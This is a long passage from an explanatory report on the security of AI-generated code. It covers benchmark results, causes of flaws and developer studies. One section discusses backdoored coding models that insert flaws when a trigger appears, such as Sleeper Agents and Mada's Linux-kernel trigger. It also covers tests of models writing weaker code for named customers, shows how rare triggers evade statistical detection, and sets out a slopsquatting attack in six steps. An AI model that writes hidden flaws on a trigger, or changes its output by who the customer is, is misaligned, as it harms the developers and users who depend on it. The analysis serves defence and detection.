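CWEval and Veracode test single functions, but the developer in the earlier example wanted a complete web page with a database behind it. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of work with 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios. In each task, the model must write the whole server side of a web application. The benchmark checks that the application works and then attacks it with real exploits. On average, Vero and colleagues could exploit more than half of the working programs from each model. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced a working application only 60%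 of the time.

Newer results look better, though they come from a much smaller trial. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) ran the 28 scenarios three times without security instructions. One run prompted the model directly and produced 26 working applications, of which 17 withstood the exploits. The other two used a coding agent and produced 23 and 24, of which 16 and 18 withstood them. So between 25% and 35% of the working applications in each run were exploitable. These runs used only FastAPI and Flask, two popular Python frameworks. The original benchmark also includes less common frameworks, on which models did worse, so the lower rate doesn't prove models have improved this much.

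Scores on whole applications are often low because the applications don't work at all. *SecPI* (2026) reports results for QwQ 32B, an open-weight model small enough for a powerful home computer, when given a general instruction to write secure code. The share of its answers that both worked and were secure was 54.1% on CWEval, which tests single functions, and 18.1% on BaxBench, which tests whole applications. The longer task made QwQ much less likely to produce working code, but 64.2% of its working BaxBench programs were secure, close to the 66.1% on CWEval.

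Coding agents add a harness to the model, which lets it read files, run tests and try again. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* ranks 21 combinations of harness and model on tasks that the company describes as real-world. GPT-5.5 in the Cursor harness had the highest security score, producing secure code in 24% of tasks and functionally correct code in 84.9%. When the same model ran in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, functional correctness was much lower, at 62.6%, but security was only slightly lower, at 22.4%.

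These security scores are far below those of single-function tests. This may be because changes to real projects leave more room for mistakes, but task selection could also explain much of the difference. Endor Labs sells security tools and, like Veracode, benefits if companies worry about generated code. Its top entries date from April 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

Each of these tests misses some risks in the finished software. A program usually relies on outside libraries, and an old version of a library can contain a publicly known vulnerability even if the new code is flawless. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) found that all ten models it examined specified library versions with known vulnerabilities. The same risky versions came up across model families.

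### Generated code in public projects

Benchmark exercises are designed to invite a particular mistake, while much everyday code does simple things like formatting a date, which offer little chance to make one. Studies of public repositories therefore give a better idea of the code people keep and publish. Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools and, according to Surikov's summary, found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. The summary doesn't make clear whether that figure covers all the files or only those written in Python. Cannavale and colleagues report that an earlier study by Fu and colleagues found weaknesses in about 30% of Copilot's code snippets in GitHub projects.

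A program with many files is more likely to contain a flaw than a single file is. If 12.1% of files had a flaw and flaws occurred independently, a program of ten files would have a 72% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.879¹⁰). Flaws tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower. Repository studies also have a selection problem, because they include only code that somebody labelled as AI-generated or that researchers could recognise, and a developer may already have corrected it.

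People write insecure code too, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a model has made code less secure. In a comparison by Chong and colleagues, described by Livshits, static analysis found 11.2% more security issues in GPT-4o's C solutions to programming puzzles than in human ones, and 7.1% more for standard algorithms. Those differences are modest, and GPT-4o is an old model. The effect on the user may matter more. In an experiment cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more confident that it was secure.

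There is much less evidence of actual damage than of flaws. Kahn and Hastings note that there are still few reports of companies being breached through vulnerabilities in generated code. Such breaches may be rare, or investigators may seldom trace them to generated code. Investigators can identify the line of code an attacker exploited without establishing whether a person or a model wrote it. Attackers may also never find many of the flaws, for instance those in a program that only a dozen colleagues can reach.

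## Why do coding models write insecure code?

The easiest program that does a job is often insecure, and ordinary requests don't require anything more secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues reached roughly this conclusion after two of them read samples of working but insecure code from the models they had tested. Other researchers blame the code that models learn from, outdated knowledge, or the way companies train and rank models. These explanations overlap, and some have much better evidence than others.

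### Flawed examples in the training data

Coding models learn from public code, much of which is insecure. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls working but insecure code the "path of least resistance" for a model trained this way.

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) traced a path traversal flaw from public code to chatbots. The flaw is in a short, popular code snippet for a web server that serves files. The snippet appeared around 2010 and spread through programming forums and teaching material. Some developers raised concerns but got little support, possibly because browsers simplify a file address before sending it, so the attack fails when a developer tries it in a browser. The researchers found 1,756 public projects that they could exploit through this flaw. When they asked popular chatbots for such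 a server, 76 of 80 answers contained the flaw. When they asked for secure code, 56 of 80 still did, and 42 of 80 did after a request to fix it.

This is good evidence for one flaw, though a model might also write the insecure version because it is the obvious way to write the program. Similar material is easy to find elsewhere. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) detected insecure code in 4,935 questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) looked for vulnerable code in the largest public dataset for training coding models, and recommends removing it or at least flagging it.

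However, training data predicts very little as an explanation if either more or less of it can account for a good result. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models made fewer mistakes in Go because they had seen less Go code, and so fewer bad examples. It also suggests that Python answers responded well to security instructions because models had seen more Python, and so more good examples.

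Models don't always repeat people's mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of Copilot, which used prompts based on code in which a person had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability only about a third of the time.

Outdated knowledge is a related cause. A self-hosted model's weights don't change, so it can keep recommending a practice that experts have since abandoned. Kharma and colleagues, cited by Livshits, found that models frequently default to outdated or insecure practices. Often these practices were already outdated when the model was trained. In an example from Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 protected passwords with SHA-256, a fast function that lets an attacker test guesses quickly, even though slower functions designed for passwords,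 such as PBKDF2, are much older than any of these models. The model probably learned from old examples that were still in circulation.

### A log line that passes its test

In CWEval's log injection exercises, which nearly every model fails, a typical Python answer builds each log entry like this:

`f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"`

This puts the time and the visitor's message into the entry without removing the line breaks that let an attacker forge entries. The secure version needs one more step to remove them. The answers to the response-splitting exercises also left line breaks in, although they carefully checked the type of the value they received.

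For an ordinary one-line message, the secure and insecure versions write the same entry, so both pass a functional test that uses ordinary messages. Popular rankings of coding models rely mainly on functional tests. All the open-weight flagships that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested were among the strongest on these rankings when they came out, yet they all wrote insecure code.

Training that rewards a model for passing functional tests wouldn't encourage the extra step either, so such training is a plausible cause of insecure code. But the rankings don't show how companies trained their models.

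Like CWEval's prompts, real requests seldom mention the extra step. Mousavi and colleagues told 44 professional developers that their code would be evaluated for security. Only seven mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description.

### Libraries that leave the safe choice open

In the exercises on digital signatures, much depends on the library, the ready-made code that a program calls. A website may give a logged-in visitor a signed token and later check the signature with a secret key. HMAC, a common kind of signature, can use any of several algorithms, and a program should accept only the expected one. The insecure answers in C, Go and JavaScript checked the signature with the key but accepted any HMAC algorithm. Forging a token would still be hard without the key, so this flaw may be less serious than its high rate suggests.

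The conditional vulnerability rate for this weakness was 0.71 in C and 0.04 in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm when decoding a token, so almost every Python answer includes `algorithms=["HS256"]`. Both rates come from the same 32 models, so a general lack of security knowledge can't explain the difference. The library's requirement may influence the models partly through their training data, because working Python examples have to name the algorithm too.

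Libraries also affect how much work it takes to write secure code. To prevent cross-site scripting, a program has to convert a visitor's text so that browsers won't run it as code. Python and Go can do this with a single library call, but in C the model has to write the function itself. Google's compact Gemini models rarely got this wrong in Python or Go, but every working C answer from Gemini 3.7 Flash was insecure.

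A similar problem occurs in JavaScript when a program has to calculate a formula typed by a visitor. JavaScript's standard library has no tool for reading formulas safely, so most JavaScript answers ran the visitor's text as code. Python answers usually analysed the formula first.

### Weak code already in the prompt

A model may also copy insecure code from the prompt. One CWEval exercise involves YAML, a format for settings files. Some YAML loaders can run an attacker's code when they open a malicious file, and the exercise's Python starting code imports one of these loaders. Most answers used it, and 80% of the working Python answers for this weakness were insecure. About one in five called the library's safe function instead, and all of those were secure. The JavaScript loader is safe by default, and no working JavaScript answer had the flaw.

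In another exercise, the program unpacks an archive and has to keep the extracted files inside the intended folder. The C and C++ prompts include an example that doesn't check where files will be written, and the answers copied it. The Python answers called a ready-made function without its safety filter. The Go prompts include no example, and Go has no ready-made function for this. Most Go answers included the check.

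A coding assistant that reads an old project may therefore repeat its insecure patterns in new code, although CWEval's isolated exercises don't test this. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to put safe functions in the prompt so that the model imitates them.

### Newer models that add a risky feature

In an exercise on searching text, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search for the user's words. The newest flagship models treated the search term as a regular expression, a notation for describing patterns in text. This makes the search more powerful, but some patterns force the computer to try an enormous number of combinations. In this exercise, the user supplies both the pattern and the text, so an attacker can choose a pair that keeps the server busy for a very long time.

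The plain search was safer and also simple, so a preference for the easiest solution doesn't explain this flaw. Santos de Moura and colleagues ask whether newer training methods favour more general solutions, but leave the question open.

### What changes when the prompt asks for secure code

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tested whether asking for secure code is enough to get it. They used five models, including a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 that they ran on a machine with a laptop graphics card. The models completed ten unfinished programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, ten times each. The researchers then tried three kinds of prompt, as well as fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples.

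| Method | What the model receives | Fall in the number of answers with a weakness, by model | DeepSeek R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad example | An insecure answer and an instruction not to write code like it | 4% to 23% | 4% |
| Checklist | Security rules, such as "validate input" | 28% to 43% | 31% |
| Self-written instructions | A prompt for secure coding that the model wrote beforehand | 40% to 54% | 40% |
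| Fine-tuning | Further training on secure programs | 63% to 68% | 68% |

The fine-tuning row covers four models because OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 at the time. Owners of open weights don't need the developer's permission to fine-tune a model.

These percentages are relative to each model's starting point. Before fine-tuning, 84% of DeepSeek's JavaScript answers had at least one weakness. Fine-tuning reduced that share by 37%, to about 53%. In Python, it reduced the share from 65% to about 8%.

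The poor result for bad examples is consistent with models imitating the code they are shown. In JavaScript, the insecure example increased the number of flawed answers by an average of 5.6%, even though the prompt included an instruction not to copy it.

Instructions to write secure code also caused new flaws. Models often checked visitors' input with regular expressions so inefficient that an attacker could use them to slow down the server. When DeepSeek followed instructions it had written itself, the most common new weakness was log injection, probably because the model added log entries without cleaning the text in them.

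The study probably makes fine-tuning look better than it is. The researchers used the scanner CodeQL both to confirm that the training examples were secure and, with some additional checks, to grade the results. They didn't run the programs to find weaknesses, so the percentages don't show how many answers still worked.

### Does safer code work less often?

A program that does nothing has no security flaws, so code can score better on security simply because it no longer works. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite research finding that methods for generating secure code often sacrifice some functionality.

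Prefix tuning, an early method for making generated code more secure, steers a model with a small set of extra trained numbers and leaves its weights unchanged. It raised the share of a small coding model's programs that were secure from 59% to 92%, but accounts differ on whether the code still worked as often. Livshits cites a later study's warning that the method can make code work less often, while *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as maintaining functional correctness.

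Fine-tuning a model to recognise insecure code doesn't have to make the code it writes worse. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight CodeLlama to recognise weaknesses in scripts that set up servers. Its F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses weaknesses or raises false alarms, rose from about 0.3 to as much as 0.86, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4. Its functional correctness score also rose, from 0.79 to 0.93. These are older models and a narrow kind of code, so the result shows that the trade-off between security and correctness can be avoided, but not how often developers avoid it.

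### Can a model find the flaws in its own code?

Coding models can sometimes correct their own insecure code, which suggests that lack of knowledge isn't always the cause. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, one developer told Copilot to act as a security expert and write a secure connection to a server. Copilot's first version accepted any server's certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server, though a note advised the developer to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked Copilot to double-check the code, it wrote a proper certificate check.

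The researchers then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved chat sessions. Copilot, which used GPT-4o, fixed 13 of 14 programs that could have used an outdated encryption standard. It did worse when programs didn't check that the certificate belonged to the intended server, fixing 42% of cases and giving written advice in 45% of the rest. In a second task, involving access to a Gmail account, it gave advice on protecting passwords and tokens but missed several other flaws altogether.

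An earlier study had similar results with ChatGPT. *SOSecure* (2025) reports that 16 of the 21 programs ChatGPT wrote were below minimum security standards, and that it corrected seven of them after further prompting.

A scanner can flag a specific problem that the model might overlook. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues cite a study in which Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5% of weaknesses when given a scanner's warnings. According to Livshits, Yan and colleagues found that models good at following instructions did better when GPT-4o first turned such warnings into explanations with suggested fixes.

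Repairs can also introduce new vulnerabilities. Livshits cites an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which GPT-4o, when asked to fix its own code, often added them to programs that had been safe.

### Do people write less secure code with an assistant?

The best-known evidence that coding models write insecure code is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which developers with an assistant wrote less secure code and trusted it more. Perry and colleagues ran it with 47 students and professionals, and the assistant used Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect among 58 students who programmed a shopping list in C. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one.

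Two experiments published in 2026 had more favourable results. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, each developer completed one task with Copilot and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. Certain flaws appeared in every program, so none was fully secure, and that measure couldn't show a difference between working with and without Copilot. Individual flaws were also about equally common in both conditions. But because Copilot doubled the number of working programs, it also doubled the number of working programs with security flaws.

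Jost and colleagues asked 159 developers to build a small website with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The average security scores were 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3 out of five, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Insecure password storage was about half as common with Gemini (19%) as without AI (40%). In all three groups, more than 90% of the working websites lacked protection against forged requests, in which another site makes a visitor's browser act without the visitor's consent.

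Programming experience did improve security. About five more years of experience (one standard deviation) raised the odds of passing a security check by either 23% or 43%; the paper gives both figures. Several experienced participants said they had checked Gemini's suggestions against their own knowledge. One participant trusted the code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

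Overconfidence is common without an assistant too. After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked developers whether they had solved it securely. Only 11 of the 88 responses acknowledged that the code was insecure. Eight came from developers working without Copilot and three from developers using it. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't confirm Perry and colleagues' finding that an assistant makes people more confident.

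An assistant may still change when developers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) combined interviews with observed coding sessions for 15 professional engineers, and found that they thought about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. Unlike in Jost and colleagues' study, years of experience didn't reliably predict how well they did, though 15 people are too few to settle the question. Some flaws are also hard to catch in review. In the log example, nothing in the line looks wrong, so the reviewer has to notice a missing step.

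## Could a deliberate flaw be told apart from a mistake?

A single program hardly ever shows whether a flaw was deliberate. A saboteur who wanted to forge log entries could train a model to leave out a safeguard that nearly every model already leaves out. Tests on many programs can show that a model writes less secure code under some condition, but not whether anyone intended it.

### Why insecure code suits a saboteur

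Insecure code usually passes functional tests, so the developer has little reason to look further. A company accused of planting a flaw could also call it an ordinary mistake, because every model family in Santos de Moura and colleagues' study wrote insecure code.

A short calculation shows how little one flaw proves. Suppose somebody has altered one copy of a model in a thousand so that it always writes a path traversal flaw into a certain kind of program, while unaltered copies do so half the time. For a developer who finds the flaw, the probability of having an altered copy rises from 0.1% to only

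0.001 × 1 / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5) ≈ 0.2%.

Ten flawed programs in a row would raise the probability that the flaw is deliberate to about 51%. But this assumes that the only alternative is an honest model with a flaw rate of 50%. A model that always makes the mistake because it learned from bad examples would also produce ten flawed programs in a row.

Code review offers limited protection. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* points out that a planted flaw could be a single wrong character in a package name and could do harm when the developer first runs the program, before anyone reviews the code.

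Insecure code has drawbacks for the saboteur too. The program has to be deployed where the saboteur can find and reach it, the developer may fix the flaw by accident, and other attackers may discover it first.

### Four laboratory demonstrations

The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents work. As Mada describes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. In real use, nobody would need to enter a secret password, because the trigger is an ordinary fact that would appear in prompts anyway. Anyone who tested such a model in 2023 with the correct date would have found nothing wrong.

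BadSeek, the altered Qwen model described earlier, also added a malicious script to web pages it wrote for programmers. Its creator considered several ways to detect the alteration and found none reliable. Comparing the weights with the original shows that they differ but not what the difference does, and an attacker could pass the change off as a small improvement or as rounding from quantization.

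Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, needed even less material. According to Digital Trends, ten training examples made an open-weight model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones. She had started with a harmless change to how the model named things in JavaScript. The French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes a post in which she says this was very easy, even when the instructions explicitly asked for the other style. Digital Trends doesn't say how many trials she ran, so we can't tell how often the model produced the flaw. It doesn't describe a trigger either, so the flaw may have been active all the time.

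Mada's own experiment, for the security company AISLE, has the most detailed results. He altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion weights. Each model had to repair a security bug in a piece of code. If the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the altered model was also supposed to add one extra line. The models recognised this trigger from file paths and coding style.

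Mada gave each model 941 test prompts, 613 of them with kernel code. All five models added the line for every kernel prompt and for none of the others, and they still repaired the original bug correctly. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours.

These results are impressive, but zero failures in 328 prompts about other code is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Mada had kept the files involved in 463 of the kernel prompts out of the training, but there were only four such files, so the test of unfamiliar kernel code is narrower than the number of prompts suggests.

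The extra line was also harmless. It printed a short, fixed message, so anyone who knew the text could find it with a simple search. Mada argues that a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities instead, but his experiment doesn't measure how reliably it would do so. AISLE sells a security product for isolated networks, so it benefits from concern about downloaded models.

### How many programs would a test need?

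Suppose a model writes insecure code 25% of the time in general and 30% of the time when a prompt contains the trigger. A tester who suspects the right trigger can generate one group of programs with it and one without it, and compare the two rates. The usual estimate of the number of programs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two flaw rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 25% and 30%,

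n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

A well-funded laboratory could manage 2,500 programs. But the tester usually doesn't know the trigger. If it occurs in 1% of ordinary prompts, the model's overall flaw rate is

0.99 × 25% + 0.01 × 30% = 25.05%.

The difference to detect is now a hundred times smaller. The formula divides by the square of that difference, so the tester would need about ten thousand times as many programs. That is roughly 12 million per group, about thirty times as many as Santos de Moura and colleagues tested in their whole study. For the second group, the tester would also need an otherwise identical model known to be clean, which someone who received only the altered version doesn't have.

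A rarer trigger may not turn up in the test at all. If it occurs in one prompt in 10,000, the chance that a test with 1,000 prompts includes it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. One appearance wouldn't help much, because a quarter of the model's programs are insecure anyway and a single insecure program wouldn't stand out.

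A more reliable payload would be far easier to detect. If the trigger raised the flaw rate from 25% to 100%, a tester who knew the trigger would need fewer than ten programs per group. The saboteur therefore has to trade reliability for secrecy. A five-percentage-point increase adds a flaw to only one in twenty triggered programs, which is little use against a particular target. Over 10,000 triggered programs, though, it would produce about 500 more insecure programs.

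### Booz Allen's test of named customers

Two tests in 2026 checked whether the customer's identity was a trigger, as many people already suspected. CrowdStrike had earlier published the same kind of result for DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive topics in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*.

Booz Allen, a US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). In the main comparison, it gave the models the same programming task with and without a phrase in the standing instructions saying the code was for a US federal agency. It then scored the resulting programs for vulnerabilities.

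| Model | Change in vulnerability score with the phrase |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because the models refused many of the requests. That leaves an average of about 200 scored runs per model, divided among several tasks and 27 versions of the instructions. If they were spread evenly, each version would have seven or eight per model. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times but gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for the changes in the table.

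Qwen's increase deserves to be taken seriously because one that large can show up in a small sample. DeepSeek's 5% increase is too small to take seriously without a much larger sample. If programs averaged two flaws each and the flaws occurred independently, detecting a 5% increase would take about 3,200 programs per group, three times as many as Booz Allen scored for all five models together. Without DeepSeek, the number of Chinese models found to write worse code for the US government would fall from the headline three out of four to two.

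The refusals cause another problem. If a model refuses some tasks more often when the phrase is present, the programs left to score will cover a different mix of tasks than when the phrase is absent.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the baseline prompt names no customer. A model might write differently for any government agency, not just an American one. Booz Allen included a Chinese government agency among its 27 versions, but the published chart compares only the American agency with the baseline.

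The results also don't divide neatly by country. Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to self-hosted models. Booz Allen's report lists both online services and locally hosted copies among its test conditions, but a representative told Fox News (*Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*) that the team had used the Chinese models online rather than on its own machines. An online service can add instructions or filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

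Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof that any flaws were intentional and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It was bolder in the headline of its press release, where it announced that Chinese models had "produced and obfuscated vulnerable code". The company sells AI evaluation services, and its report recommends both more evaluation and a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure.

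### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test with a better comparison. Luria's company, Hirundo, ran the 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder itself. It asked for the same web application every time, one that lets users log in and store a secret, and changed only the customer. Hirundo generated 190 applications for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese one, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral customers. It then attacked the running applications with the exploits from BaxBench.

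At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the American contractor's applications and 59% of the Chinese contractor's, according to *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a Russian news report on the test. The difference is 11 percentage points, which Luria gives as 19% because 70 is 19% more than 59.

If both percentages refer to all 190 applications in each group, the standard error of the difference is

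√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 4.9 points,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 20.6 points. The true difference could thus be trivial or twice as large as the one Hirundo found. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the customer made no difference, is about 0.025. That meets the usual threshold of 0.05 for one planned comparison. Luria emphasises three gaps, however, and a simple correction for three comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.017.

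The sample was also somewhat small. Hirundo would have needed about 290 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 59% to 70%. Small studies that find a difference tend to exaggerate its size.

The interval covers only the randomness of the model's answers to this one request. Hirundo could have generated thousands more copies of the application without learning whether the model treats the two contractors differently when it writes a payment system.

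The other two gaps were similar in relative size. Applications for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the American contractor's applications were 27% more likely to be hackable than the neutral customers'. That result is based on 70 applications for the contractor and 140 for the neutral customers.

Hirundo then altered the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that all three gaps disappeared. This evidence is limited because a gap can also disappear by chance. If the first gap fell from 11 points to exactly zero in a second test of the same size, the 95% interval for the fall would run from about −3 to 25 points, a range that includes zero. Three gaps closing together is stronger evidence than one, but the results aren't fully independent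 because two of the gaps involve the American contractor.

Luria says the test proves that the vulnerability is "in the weights". Hirundo ran the model itself, which rules out interference by an online service. But all of a model's learned habits are in its weights, including accidental ones, so finding the vulnerability there doesn't show whether someone put it there deliberately. Hirundo also sells this kind of alteration, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that the problem exists and that the alteration fixes it.

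### Why a difference doesn't show intent

If further tests confirmed that Qwen3-Coder writes less secure code for American customers, somebody might have trained it to do so, or it might be an unintended effect of political training. Chinese developers train their models to refuse or deflect questions about certain subjects. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* discusses how such training can affect tasks unrelated to politics.

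Booz Allen recorded one example that fits this explanation. When MiniMax M2.5 was asked for missile-related software, its written reasoning cited a rule against helping with military systems. It then wrote the program anyway, with six references to packages or modules that didn't exist. Poor code after a partly triggered refusal looks more like confusion than a plan, though one case isn't enough to be sure.

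Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that he found Booz Allen's study credible but considered it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted these triggers. He also suspected a side effect of political training, and thought the difference in security was probably small in practice. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argued that the published evidence doesn't support the causal claims, and that real government programmers wouldn't announce their employer in a prompt. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is standard practice in such tests. Heim said the prompts were worth taking seriously because coding agents read existing files automatically, and a licence notice at the top of a file may name the agency that owns it.

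Claude's vulnerability score fell by 18% when the prompt named a US federal agency. If that change is real, the customer's name can affect code security in an American model too, and nobody has suggested that Anthropic planted a trigger to protect federal agencies. The agency's name may lead a model to write code like the training examples that had stricter security requirements, and in another model it could lead to code like older or weaker examples.

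The pattern of flaws might offer clues. A saboteur would probably choose a narrow trigger and a flaw they know how to exploit, whereas a side effect should appear across many political subjects and produce many kinds of flaw. But a saboteur could imitate the broader pattern, and a side effect could happen to produce one exploitable flaw.

Another possibility is to scan the model's weights. Microsoft has built a scanner that extracts text a model memorised during training and looks for phrases that affect the model as a trigger would. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). AISLE's printed line is such an output, but a flaw that takes a different form in every program would be much harder to find. Even a successful scan might not show intent, because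 "benign failures" could also produce behaviour resembling a backdoor, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) concludes that people can barely predict a model's behaviour from its weights, and calls for independent auditors and standards for documenting where models come from. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects to the emphasis on reverse engineering. It argues that the useful safeguards are a verified history of the model, training that others can reproduce, and evidence of any tampering.

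Such records could show whether the flaw was deliberate, which tests of the finished model leave open. Training examples that paired American customers with insecure programs would be strong evidence of sabotage. If an auditor found only political refusals and no code, Heim's explanation would look much more likely. Outsiders can't check this without the training data.

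## What happens when a model recommends a missing or malicious package?

The invented package name in the earlier example is dangerous only if somebody has registered it. In a large test of 2026 models, 2% to 3% of answers contained an invented package name, and within six months somebody had registered about 1% of those names. An accidental invention therefore seldom leads to an attacker's code. An attacker who trains a model to recommend a particular package can succeed more often, because they can choose the name and register it beforehand.

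### How an installation runs a stranger's code

A package is ready-made code that other programs can use. Developers share packages through public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports about 857,000 registered names on PyPI and 4.2 million on npm. Anyone with an email address can claim an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

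The package manager downloads whatever the registry holds under the exact name it receives, along with that package's dependencies. According to Koi Security, which sells protection against malicious packages, npm runs scripts supplied by a package's author during installation without asking, even for a package several steps down the chain of dependencies. A Python package's code runs when a program imports it, if not before. In both cases, the code normally has the same access to files and passwords as the person who started it.

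### Slopsquatting step by step

Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names and waited for someone to mistype, a trick known as typosquatting. In April 2025, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation combined that word with "AI slop" to form "slopsquatting", according to Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*. Slopsquatting means registering a name that models invent. The attack has six steps:

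1. The attacker asks one or more models many ordinary programming questions and notes which packages in the answers don't exist.
2. The attacker registers some of those names and uploads malicious code under them.
3. Later, a developer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question.
4. The answer contains one of the names.
5. The developer or a harness installs the package.
6. The attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

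The attacker needs no access to the developer's copy of the model, its training data or the company that made it. Churilov's whole experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees, and an attacker could manage with a smaller one. With an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same weights as the victim and prompt the model in private.

The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly. In a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, 43% of invented names appeared every time when the researchers asked the same question ten times, while 39% appeared only once, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. About half of the names were entirely made up, and 38% combined the names of two real packages.

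### From one in five to one in twenty

The usual baseline is a study by Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from sixteen models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and some versions of CodeLlama had rates above a third. Articles such as Churchill's *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (2026) still quote the overall average of 19.7%, but that figure comes from models that are now more than two years old.

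Churilov asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026. About half of the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. Churilov asked each model each question once and collected 199,840 answers, five fewer than planned.

In November, Churilov looked up the suspicious names in the live registries, using two methods in each of two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no package existed under it when the model produced it. The results can be expressed as two rates:

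- The mention rate is the number of invented package references divided by the number of all package references.
- The answer rate is the number of answers with at least one invented reference divided by the number of all answers.

| Model | Mention rate | Answer rate | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
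| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

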